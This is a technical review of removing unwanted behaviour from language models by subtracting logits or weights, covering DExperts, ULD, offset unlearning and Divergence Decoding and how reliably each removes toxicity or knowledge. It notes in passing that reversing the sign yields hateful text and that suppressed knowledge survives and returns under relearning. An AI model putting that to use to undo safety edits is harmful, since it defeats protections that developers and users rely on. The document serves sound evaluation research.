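# How reliably does arithmetic on model outputs or weights remove unwanted behavior

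## Logits, weights and what it means to remove a behavior

A large language model learns grammar and facts from vast amounts of text, but it also picks up things its developers do not want, such as insults, private details, passages of copyrighted books, and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The cleanest way to remove these would be to delete the offending text and train the model again from scratch. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this takes too much computing to be practical for large models. Researchers in the field of machine unlearning therefore look for ways to make a trained model forget that require less computing.

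One family of methods tries to remove unwanted behavior by subtraction. An engineer trains a second model to show the behavior, works out what sets that model apart, and subtracts this difference from the model being corrected. The subtraction can act on the logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next words, or on the weights, which are the numbers stored inside the model. Either version can be written as a one-line formula, but it is harder to establish whether the behavior is gone or has only stopped showing, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines removal.

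### From a text to a probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

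The probabilities come at the very end of the calculation. Before that, the network produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and this score is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by raising e to each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin work through the opening "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary reduced to four words. The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "all" alone changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.53, 0.24 and 0.13. The probability of "the" rises from a third to more than a half, although its logit is unchanged. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also warns that a token's probability does not depend on its own logit alone. The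 softmax redistributes the probability removed from one token among all the others, whether or not they are wanted.

Lowering a logit by d divides the token's odds against every other token by exp(d), so no finite subtraction brings its probability to zero. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the edited example it would never produce "all" again, but random sampling would still produce it about one time in ten. A tester who looked only at greedy output would wrongly conclude that the edit had eliminated the token. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists testing only with greedy decoding among the weaknesses of current evaluations.

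### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's parameters, most of which are weights, are the numbers that determine how it calculates logits from text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Training sets their values. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program computes how improbable the actual next token was under that prediction. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Depending on those texts, it can make a model better at contracts or make it abusive.

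Ren and colleagues describe knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of parameters, which is why nobody can simply find the weights that produce insults, for example, and delete them.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common substitute that takes fewer. As Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Weights to Activations*, LoRA rests on the assumption that the change a weight matrix needs is of low rank, so the product of two thin matrices can express it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 update is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The original matrix stays frozen during training, and the two thin ones form an adapter that an engineer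 can store separately, remove, or add into the original.

Ren and colleagues conclude that LoRA cannot truly erase anything, because it freezes the base model. This is clearly true while the adapter stays separate. Merging the adapter into the base model changes the weights as other edits do, though the change is limited to low rank, and what it erased has to be tested.

### Where the subtraction happens

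Call the model that someone wants to change the base model. An anti-expert is a second model trained to show the unwanted behavior. Subtraction on the outputs computes, for every token of every answer,

z = z_base − α · z_anti

where α is the strength. Both models have to run side by side for as long as the system is in use. Subtraction on the weights happens once:

θ_new = θ_base − λ · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

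Here θ is all of the model's weights, θ_tuned is the weights after fine-tuning on the unwanted behavior, and λ is again the strength. The difference in brackets is the task vector. The result is a single ordinary model that runs no slower than the original.

Output subtraction requires two models with the same vocabulary, so that each position in the list of logits refers to the same token in both, but the models can differ in size. Weight subtraction requires two models derived from the same pretrained model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Reordering the units within a layer, and their connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings. Two networks trained independently will have settled on unrelated orderings, so subtracting one from the other entry by entry is meaningless.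 Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model largely keep its ordering, so their weights still correspond.

Output subtraction does not change the base model, so Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, class it with external filters. Anyone who holds the weights can restore the old behavior by leaving out the subtraction, although a customer who sees only the combined output cannot. Weight subtraction changes the stored numbers, so it could in principle remove something from the model. Ren and colleagues class weight subtraction as a method intended to remove behavior and output subtraction as one intended to suppress it, but they are classifying by intent, which does not show what either method achieves.

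Activation steering is related to arithmetic on logits and on weights, and is easy to confuse with them. Each layer between the input and the logits produces a vector of intermediate values, called its activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines steering as a change to these values while the model runs, with the parameters held fixed. The usual method takes the average activations on examples that show some trait, subtracts the average on examples that do not, and adds the resulting vector to the activations of a chosen layer. A vector can also be subtracted. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), adding a vector is used to promote a model's tendency to call a tool, and subtracting it is used to suppress that tendency. Like subtraction on the logits, steering leaves the weights unchanged. But only the softmax follows a subtraction on the logits, while steered activations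 still pass through the later layers, so the same vector can affect the logits differently from one context to the next.

### Two models with the same answers

Suppose one model has never seen Korean, and another was trained on a billion tokens of it and then edited so that it no longer produces any. If the two give the same answers to every prompt in the test set, what could distinguish them?

More of the same prompts will not do it. One could try prompts that the test's designers did not think of, or look at the activations, or start teaching both models Korean and see which is quicker. Four tests of rising strictness come out of this:

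1. Test prompts: the behavior is rarer on the prompts chosen for the test.
2. Other prompts: it is also rarer on prompts of another kind, such as paraphrases, other languages or deliberate attempts to trick the model.
3. Relearning: it does not return quickly under brief fine-tuning, compared with a model that never had it.
4. Retrained model: the edited model matches one trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

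Suppressing a behavior means it no longer appears in the tests somebody ran, while removing it means the model is no closer to the behavior than a model that never learned it.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests whether an edit carries over to other prompts by editing models with examples in a few languages and then questioning them in others. It measures R = (p_edited − p_retrained) / (p_unedited − p_retrained), where p is the probability a model gives to the correct answer. R is 0 if the edited model matches the retrained one and 1 if the edit had no effect. In an invented example, the unedited model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 and the retrained model 0.10. If the edited model gives it 0.10 in English and 0.45 in Swahili, R is 0 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, so asking in Swahili recovers half of what the edit was meant to remove.

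Relearning is evidence that the knowledge was still there only if the edited model learns faster than the comparison model, because any capable network will learn almost anything with enough fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on half of the forgotten facts and testing on the other half also helps, since a fact that comes back without appearing in the new training data must have been in the model already.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that match retraining without the unwanted data. Training involves chance, so even two retrained models differ. Their definition therefore requires the two procedures to produce the same distribution of models, exactly or within a stated tolerance. A model that refuses every question on a topic scores perfectly on most forgetting tests but doesn't match a retrained model, which would often get such questions partly right.

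The standard also needs a precisely specified set of data to leave out, such as a list of invented biographies. "Toxicity" and "help with bombs" are too vague for this. For the latter, somebody must first decide whether the set includes general chemistry. Yoon and colleagues would prefer another word for such targets, such as suppression or alignment. Nobody can say exactly which retrained model a detoxified one should resemble, so comparisons have to use a clean model that is only similar.

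The word "matches" in the definition is also too weak, because it allows models to be compared on outputs alone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built almost the same pair of models as in the thought experiment, one trained on English and Korean, the other on English only. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the two were almost identical, yet it still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. A fresh network trained to copy the same outputs had almost no such advantage, so the advantage came from the old weights. Removal therefore requires a model to match the retrained one in how it responds to further training as well as in its outputs.

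*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested which methods can distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that learned it and then went through unlearning. The experiments used two small models, of 124 and 596 million parameters, and the birth cities of invented people. Some copies never learned the cities of 48 of those people. Other copies learned them and then went through unlearning that could change only the upper layers, so the facts were certain to survive in the lower layers. The models' answers barely separated the two groups, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Probes (simple classifiers that try to read the city off the activations), the logit lens (which computes logits from a middle layer as if it were the last) and relearning scored 0.65 to 1.00.

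Probing and relearning then gave different results on real unlearning methods. After unlearning with two methods based on fine-tuning, probes detected no more of the facts than in a model that had never learned them. Relearning was still faster than in that model, so a negative probe result does not establish removal either.

Kaleem also found a sign of the hidden knowledge in the outputs. When the smaller model had never learned about a person, it gave that person's true birthplace an average log-probability of −9.0. The two versions with the facts still hidden gave it −28 and −46. Never having learned about a person would not lead a model to rank the true birthplace so far below the alternatives. General damage explains some of the drop, which also appeared for people whom no model had learned, but not all of it. Subtraction seems especially prone to this error, because its strength can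 be set freely and nothing stops it from pushing the probability below that of a model that never learned the fact. The models were tiny and the facts were single words, and freezing the lower layers is only one way for knowledge to stay hidden.

### The yardsticks

An edit has a target, the behavior that should go, and controls, the behaviors that should stay as they were. Its selectivity is how far it weakens the target while leaving the controls intact. A handful of measures recur throughout the literature:

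- RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from web text. The model completes them, and a classifier estimates how toxic the completions are.
- ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some toxic and some harmless, which can serve as prompts in the same way.
- Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that it is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a rise after an edit is a common sign of damage.
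- TOFU contains questions and answers about fictitious authors. The model first learns all of them by fine-tuning and then has to forget some, which makes a retrained model cheap enough to compare with.
- MUSE does something similar with real texts and scores six aspects of the result. It uses a retrained model to check for privacy leaks, but for memorized content it mainly counts overlapping words and treats fewer as better.
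- WMDP has roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, chosen to lie close to dangerous knowledge without containing it.
- MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and usually serves as a control for general knowledge.

Most of these numbers cover only the test prompts. TOFU was built for the stricter comparison with a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use its questions without that model. WMDP never included a retrained model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reason that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is fair for a model that nobody has edited, but it is in dispute for one edited to lower its score.

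## Subtracting the logits of a model trained to be toxic

Toxicity is a convenient target for subtraction. Insults are plentiful online and people have labelled many of them, so it is easy to train an anti-expert, a model that produces toxic text. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name, short for "decoding-time experts", that detoxification studies still use as a baseline five years later. It combines three language models: the base model, an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic online comments, and an expert fine-tuned on harmless comments from the same source.

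For every token, the system runs all three models on the same text and computes

z = z_base + α · (z_expert − z_anti)

A token's logit falls if the anti-expert scores it higher than the expert does, and rises if the expert scores it higher. The softmax then turns z into probabilities, and the system draws a token and adds it to the text, which all three models receive for the next step.

### A single step

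Suppose the text so far is "After the meeting he called her" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| | "stupid" | "back" | "later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert logit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-expert logit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined logit, α = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Combined logit, α = 2 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability, base model alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
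| Probability, α = 1 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Probability, α = 2 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The probability of the insult falls from 0.67 to 0.11 at α = 1 and to 0.006 at α = 2. Most of the lost probability goes to "back", which the expert favors.

Because e raised to a sum is a product, the same step also works directly on probabilities:

p ∝ p_base · (p_expert / p_anti)^α

The ∝ sign means the results still need to be divided by their total. In the example, the expert gives "stupid" a probability of 0.21 and the anti-expert gives it 0.79, so the ratio is 0.27. The ratios for "back" and "later" are 5.4 and 2.0. Multiplying the base probabilities by these ratios gives 0.18, 1.32 and 0.18, and dividing by the total of 1.68 gives the same 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11 as before.

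Liu and colleagues call this a product of experts, a term from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. When probabilities are multiplied, a single model can make a token unlikely by giving it a very low probability, whereas averaging would let a single model make a token likely. The method divides by the anti-expert's probability, so the anti-expert makes a token unlikely by giving it a high probability.

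### Keeping absurd tokens out

Dividing by a probability is risky when the probability is tiny. For example, suppose a sensible token has a base probability of 0.5, and the expert and anti-expert agree on it. A nonsensical token has a probability of 0.0001 under both the base model and the expert, but 0.0000001 under the anti-expert, so the ratio is 1,000. At α = 2 the ratio is squared to a million, which gives the nonsensical token a weight of 100 against 0.5 for the sensible one. The system would then choose the nonsensical token about 99 times in 100 because of a difference between two numbers that are probably just noise.

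To prevent this, Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.9. They set every other logit to minus infinity before combining the models' logits. The expert and anti-expert can then only reorder tokens that were already fairly probable under the base model. In the three-token example, "stupid" and "back" together reach 0.91, so "later" would drop out.

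This safeguard also limits what DExperts can suppress. If the base model gives a single token a probability of 0.9 or more, that token is the only one left on the list, and the system will output it whatever the value of α, even if the token is a slur.

A related method, contrastive decoding, needs a similar safeguard. It subtracts the logits of a weaker model, usually a much smaller one, which nobody has trained to misbehave. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, give its formula, which in the notation used here is

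z = (1 + α) · z_base − α · z_weak

The aim is better writing and reasoning. Tokens that the strong model favors and the weak one does not are often the more informative ones, so the subtraction raises them. (Papers on contrastive decoding call the strong model the "expert", but it has the role of the base model here.)

Its plausibility mask keeps a token only if the base model gives it at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. Shao and colleagues use a tenth, so a token's logit may be at most 2.3 below the highest one. All three tokens in the example would pass. The subtraction has little effect when the base model is confident, because few or no alternatives pass, but it can affect the choice more when many continuations are reasonable.

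A mask designed to produce good prose may not suit detoxification. Shao and colleagues wanted a model to rewrite toxic sentences while preserving their meaning, and report that ordinary contrastive decoding often suppressed useful tokens and produced incoherent text. Their variant leaves most logits unchanged and lowers only those of tokens that a toxic model rates higher than the base model does. It lowers them more when the two models' predictions are further apart.

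### The 2021 experiment

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, as their base model. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked that way. Both were versions of GPT-2, and each came in three sizes.

The researchers took 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure, average maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A second measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity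 under a larger GPT-2 model. They set the strength α to 2 after examining the trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

| System | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unedited | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
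| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small auxiliaries | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large auxiliaries | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts strongly suppresses toxicity without changing the base model. It cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by about three quarters, and its output was less toxic and more fluent than that of GeDi, a rival method that uses a language model as a classifier to reweight each possible next token. Still, one harmless prompt in eight led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

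DExperts worked with small auxiliary models and little training data. Versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters suppressed toxicity slightly better than those with 774 million, though the resulting text was less fluent. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, DExperts reached roughly GeDi's level of toxicity. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada, whose weights OpenAI kept private. OpenAI's interface provided the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, and adjusting those was enough to reduce the average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

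Human judges saw a smaller difference than the table shows. They compared pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from unedited GPT-2, and called the DExperts one less toxic 10 percent more often than the reverse. They rated the two equally fluent. The toxicity results probably differ because of the sampling. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without DExperts, so the two in a random pair are often equally harmless. The table uses the worst of 25 continuations, which selects the cases where the method matters.

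### Why the expert matters

Subtracting the anti-expert alone gave an average maximum toxicity of 0.352 at a perplexity of 52.0. Adding a large expert lowered toxicity to 0.314 and perplexity to 32.4. The expert on its own was nearly as toxic as unedited GPT-2, so its benefit does not come from being especially non-toxic.

The anti-expert, a model fine-tuned on toxic comments, learns to be toxic, but it also learns the usual topics, slang and sentence lengths of website comments. Subtracting its logits penalizes all of this. The expert helps because it learned the same commenting style from harmless comments, so the style largely cancels in the difference z_expert − z_anti, and what remains is closer to toxicity alone.

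The version without an expert also uses a slightly different formula. Liu and colleagues put the base model in the expert's place, which gives (1 + α) · z_base − α · z_anti, the same form as contrastive decoding. In the three-token example with α = 2, this leaves "stupid" with a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.006 for the full method. It also triples the base model's logits, which makes likely tokens even likelier wherever the anti-expert doesn't counteract the increase. This may partly explain why the continuations became more alike. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73, while the full method kept it at 0.84.

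The expert's role is clearer in the researchers' other task, controlling whether a text is positive or negative. They trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, and collected prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. Subtracting the negative model alone made 4.4 percent of continuations positive. Adding the positive model as well raised this to 36.4 percent. The two methods used different strengths (2.0 and 3.2), so the comparison isn't quite fair, but steering away from negative sentiment clearly did little to make the text positive. The positive model alone reached 43.8 percent, but its perplexity was much higher because it tended to turn every text into a film review.

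Making α negative reverses the effect, so the text becomes more negative or more toxic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to generate hateful text.

### The 2026 replication

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small as the base model and the small expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues released. They generated one continuation per prompt. The share of continuations that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API was 4.2 percent without DExperts and zero with it.

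The 4.2 percent baseline is compatible with the 52 percent in the original study, because the first is the share of single continuations that are toxic and the second is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every prompt had the same 4.2 percent rate, 66 percent of prompts would produce at least one. Rates vary from prompt to prompt, which brings the 66 percent down.

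Surana and colleagues' perfect score is harder to reconcile with the original result. When Liu and colleagues used the small auxiliaries, 11.8 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, so at least 0.47 percent of all continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues found none, despite using a lower strength of 1.5. They describe their prompts only as a subset of the benchmark, so a small sample could explain the difference.

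A repetition penalty could also have contributed to the drop in toxicity from 4.2 percent to zero. Surana and colleagues found that DExperts produced repetitive text, so they reduced α from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a penalty of 1.2, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. They list the penalty for the DExperts runs but not for the baseline. The penalty could reduce toxicity on its own by making the model less likely to repeat an insult or pick up a hostile word from the prompt. It is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since Liu and colleagues got a large reduction without one. But without a run of unedited GPT-2 with the same penalty, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to subtraction. Surana and colleagues also didn't measure perplexity, so they have no quantitative support for their statement that quality remained acceptable.

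Surana and colleagues also tried prompts from ToxiGen, whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs. 98.5 percent of the DExperts continuations scored below the threshold, and they interpret the drop from 100 percent as brittleness against implicit hate speech. However, they never ran the unedited model on ToxiGen, so the result doesn't show how much toxicity DExperts removed. The unedited model might have produced 10 percent toxic continuations, or the same 1.5 percent as DExperts. They also allowed 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which gave each one more opportunity to include toxic text.

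In the replication, each continuation took about 2.0 seconds with DExperts and 0.2 seconds without it. This tenfold slowdown is probably due to the implementation, since Liu and colleagues measured slowdowns of between 2.0 and 3.6 times, depending on the size of the auxiliary models. In *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that DExperts with three models of equal size took 2.97 times as long as the base model and used 3.05 times as much memory, about what one would expect from running three models instead of one.

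On ToxiGen the time rose further, to 3.2 seconds. DExperts does the same calculation for every token, whatever the prompt, so going from 20 tokens to 30 would by itself raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0. Surana and colleagues suggest that the system was working harder to find safe continuations, but DExperts doesn't search for them.

### Larger models and harder prompts

Shao and colleagues supply the missing baseline by running four base models on ToxiGen with and without DExperts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. It separates prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion from prompts about disability, which the researchers held back to test whether detoxification carries over to other kinds of hate.

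| Base model | Four main categories | Disability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 48% | 40% → 36% | 17.5 → 18.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 45% | 55% → 36% | 7.5 → 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 60% | 84% → 59% | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 29% | 56% → 25% | 10.7 → 28.2 |

DExperts reduces toxicity on ToxiGen by between a tenth and a half, and by about as much for disability as for the other groups. This is much less than the three quarters that Liu and colleagues achieved on ordinary prompts, even though Shao and colleagues tested twenty strengths to find the one that detoxified best. The largest reduction, on Falcon-7B, came with the largest loss of fluency.

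If 98.5 percent of a system's continuations are non-toxic, as in the replication, it could still produce at least one toxic continuation among 25 for as many as 31 percent of prompts. That would be better than most of the DExperts results in this table and close to those for Falcon-7B, but much further from eliminating toxic output than 98.5 percent suggests.

DExperts works even less well on prompts that already invite abuse. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reran it on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts. Each prompt got three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model nearly always pick its top token. DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 63.9 to 56.2 percent. GeDi reduced it to 25.0 percent under the same conditions, and RAD,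 which adjusts token probabilities with a trained reward model, reduced it to 12.0 percent at a moderate strength.

The low temperature probably accounts for part of this. When the model nearly always picks the most likely token, subtraction has an effect only if it makes a different token the most likely. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for the failure of another method in their comparison. Perplexity was 4.18 with DExperts and 4.13 without it, which suggests that most continuations hardly changed. A higher α might have helped, but the researchers ran DExperts at its default settings, although they tried several strengths for RAD. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using DExperts at its defaults, but it doesn't show how well subtraction could work on such prompts at its best.

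There is less evidence about recent models. The newest models on which Shao and colleagues tested DExperts, LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B, are from 2023. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which came out in 2024 and 2025, but didn't test DExperts on them because its existing implementation was built around GPT-2. Detoxification is still needed, at least for pretrained models without safety training. Unedited Llama 3.1-8B gave a toxic continuation for 61.7 percent of the challenging prompts, nearly the same as GPT-2 Large, and Qwen3-4B did so for 29.5 percent.

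Moving DExperts to a new model family requires training a new expert and anti-expert with that family's vocabulary. Making them much smaller than the base model reduces the compute this takes, but the evidence on whether small ones suffice is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that they worked when the base model was about six times larger. When Shao and colleagues combined a toxic model of 0.5 billion parameters with a base model of 7 billion, their contrastive method had almost no effect. But their task was rewriting toxic sentences, which the larger model already did fairly well from instructions alone, and this left less room for subtraction to help.

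They had more success using subtraction to detoxify training data. A 3-billion-parameter model rewrote toxic texts while their method subtracted a toxic model's logits, and they then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten texts. The share of ToxiGen prompts in the four main categories that GPT2-XL continued with toxic text fell from 54 to 18 percent, compared with 48 percent for DExperts. The fine-tuned model runs on its own, without subtraction, but its continuations were less varied and its perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5.

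### What a toxicity score misses

All of these percentages depend on an automatic classifier. According to Saglam and Kalogerias, Perspective API's classifications at the usual threshold of 0.5 agree with human raters 88 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a fall from 52 to 13 percent, but much less useful for distinguishing 98.5 percent safe from 100 percent, because a few misclassified texts could account for the whole difference.

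Classifiers of this kind also err systematically. They tend to overrate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or comes from minority writers, and they miss hostility that contains no hostile words. Surana and colleagues found such hostility in stereotypes presented as statistics, neutral-sounding words with a dehumanizing meaning, and compliments that imply an insult. They suspect that the anti-expert has the same weakness, because it learned mostly from overt abuse.

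If so, the classifier and the anti-expert miss some of the same insults. Both derive from online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. An insult that neither detects will pass through the subtraction and then get a low score, so the test will count it as a success. The 98.5 percent on ToxiGen may therefore be too high. Human judges could check this, but Liu and colleagues used them only on harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

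Perspective API also changes over time, so scores from 2021 and 2026 aren't directly comparable. Saglam and Kalogerias rescored every method they compared for this reason. Researchers will soon be unable to do this, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically and document how much research came to depend on this proprietary tool. One replacement is Detoxify, which is open source, so researchers can keep a fixed version. Saglam and Kalogerias found that it rated unedited models about as toxic as Perspective API did. That agreement helps with continuity, but both classifiers could still miss the same implicit insults.

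## Subtracting logits to withhold knowledge

The goal of withholding knowledge is to make the model answer as if it had never seen certain data, whereas the goal of subtracting toxicity is usually to leave as little of it as possible. A model trained without any text about a Peruvian novelist may still correctly guess that she was born in Lima. Subtraction should therefore lower the probability of a forgotten answer only to what a model retrained without the data would give it, which is rarely zero.

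The arithmetic is that of DExperts, including the product-of-experts form. The methods differ mainly in what the auxiliary models have to learn.

### An assistant that remembers only what should go

The usual way to make a model forget is to fine-tune it to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting a sample of other text well. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, describe two problems with this. A prediction can always get worse, so nothing stops the training before the model breaks down. The sample also covers only a little of what the model should keep. In their example, a model trained to forget Isaac Newton forgot Geoffrey Hinton's birthplace, which was not in the sample, before it forgot Aristotle's, which was in the sample. Later in training, it answered questions about all three men by repeating the word "Christmas".

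Their method, Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), reverses the task. It trains an anti-expert, which they call the assistant, to remember the unwanted text and have no preferences about anything else. The combined logits are

z = z_base − α · z_assistant

On an unrelated prompt, an ideal assistant gives every token the same logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the base model answers as before. DExperts needs an expert to cancel the commenting style that its anti-expert picks up. ULD tries to avoid needing an expert by training the assistant, its anti-expert, to pick up nothing that would have to be canceled. Both of the assistant's training goals have a best possible value, so training has a natural end point.

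The assistant consists of the first 8 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, the model's output layer and a LoRA adapter. Training changes fewer than 20 million of its about 1.1 billion parameters. The assistant automatically shares the base model's vocabulary.

The assistant has to recognize an unwanted fact in any wording, but it should not favor wrong answers to the same question. Ji and colleagues therefore trained it to remember paraphrases of the unwanted questions and answers, and to assign equal probability to every token on versions with false answers. On the TOFU task of forgetting 20 of 200 fictitious authors, forget quality was 0.52 with this extra data and 0.0000001 without it. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test comparing the edited model with a retrained one, and researchers treat the two models as indistinguishable when it is above 0.05.

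In their main experiment on the same task, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.48 and left the benchmark's combined utility score unchanged at 0.62. The best rival reached 0.29 for forget quality and 0.53 for utility. However, ULD did some damage that the utility score didn't reflect. The model's answers about the 180 authors it was supposed to remember overlapped with the reference answers by 85.9 percent, down from 98.2 percent before the edit.

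Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 400 excerpts from the Harry Potter books and then used ULD to try to undo the effect. The overlap between the model's continuations and the real text was 9.0 percent before fine-tuning, 17.0 percent after it and 4.6 percent with ULD. Perplexity on other text and accuracy on six general benchmarks barely changed. The overlap with ULD was about half the level before fine-tuning, so the subtraction seems to have removed more than the fine-tuning added, though the researchers count the low overlap as effective unlearning.

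### An offset between two small models

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of a small model. They freeze one copy, train the other, and add the difference between them to the base model's logits:

z = z_base + α · (z_trained − z_frozen)

The difference between the two copies' logits is zero at first. During training, the loss depends on the combined output of all three models, so the trained copy learns whatever correction makes the large model forget. Neither copy has to memorize the unwanted data. The method, called δ-unlearning, needs the large model's logits but not its weights, so it could in principle work on a model available only through an interface. But Huang and colleagues note that companies increasingly restrict access to full logits.

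The researchers paired Llama 2 13B with two copies of Llama 2 7B to make it forget 10 of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. They tuned each method until its answers about those authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the answers of a model retrained without those authors, which overlapped by 38.9 percent. With the simplest training objective, δ-unlearning also matched the retrained model's probability for the correct answers, at 15.2 percent. But it badly damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Overlap on the other 190 authors fell to 41.0 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the retrained model and 51.2 percent when the researchers fine-tuned the 13B model directly. Overlap on questions about real authors was higher, at 75.0 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for direct fine-tuning.

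Another objective taught the model to say that it did not have the information. The overlap on forgotten authors dropped to 36.3 percent, yet the model still gave the correct answers a probability of 91.5 percent. It therefore seemed from its replies to have forgotten, even though its probabilities showed that it retained nearly everything.

### Divergence Decoding

In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) took a more direct approach. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on the data to forget and another on the data to keep, then used the difference between the two models' logits to correct Llama 2 13B. On the news part of MUSE, the corrected model scored 20.5 for verbatim memorization and 36.4 for knowledge of the forgotten articles, compared with 21.0 and 38.1 for a retrained model. On the articles it was meant to keep, it scored 43.9, compared with 46.2 for the retrained model.

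Merchant and Levy (2026) developed this design further and tested it more thoroughly in *Divergence Decoding*. The linear version of their method uses the DExperts formula, with an anti-expert trained on the unwanted data and an expert trained without it.

The rank-based version bars the k tokens whose anti-expert logits most exceed their expert logits. It uses only the ranking of these differences, not their size, so it needs no strength α. It bars k tokens on every prompt, including unrelated ones, which becomes a problem when k is large. For testing, Merchant and Levy lowered the barred logits to the base model's k-th highest logit instead of to minus infinity, because infinite values would make the privacy score meaningless.

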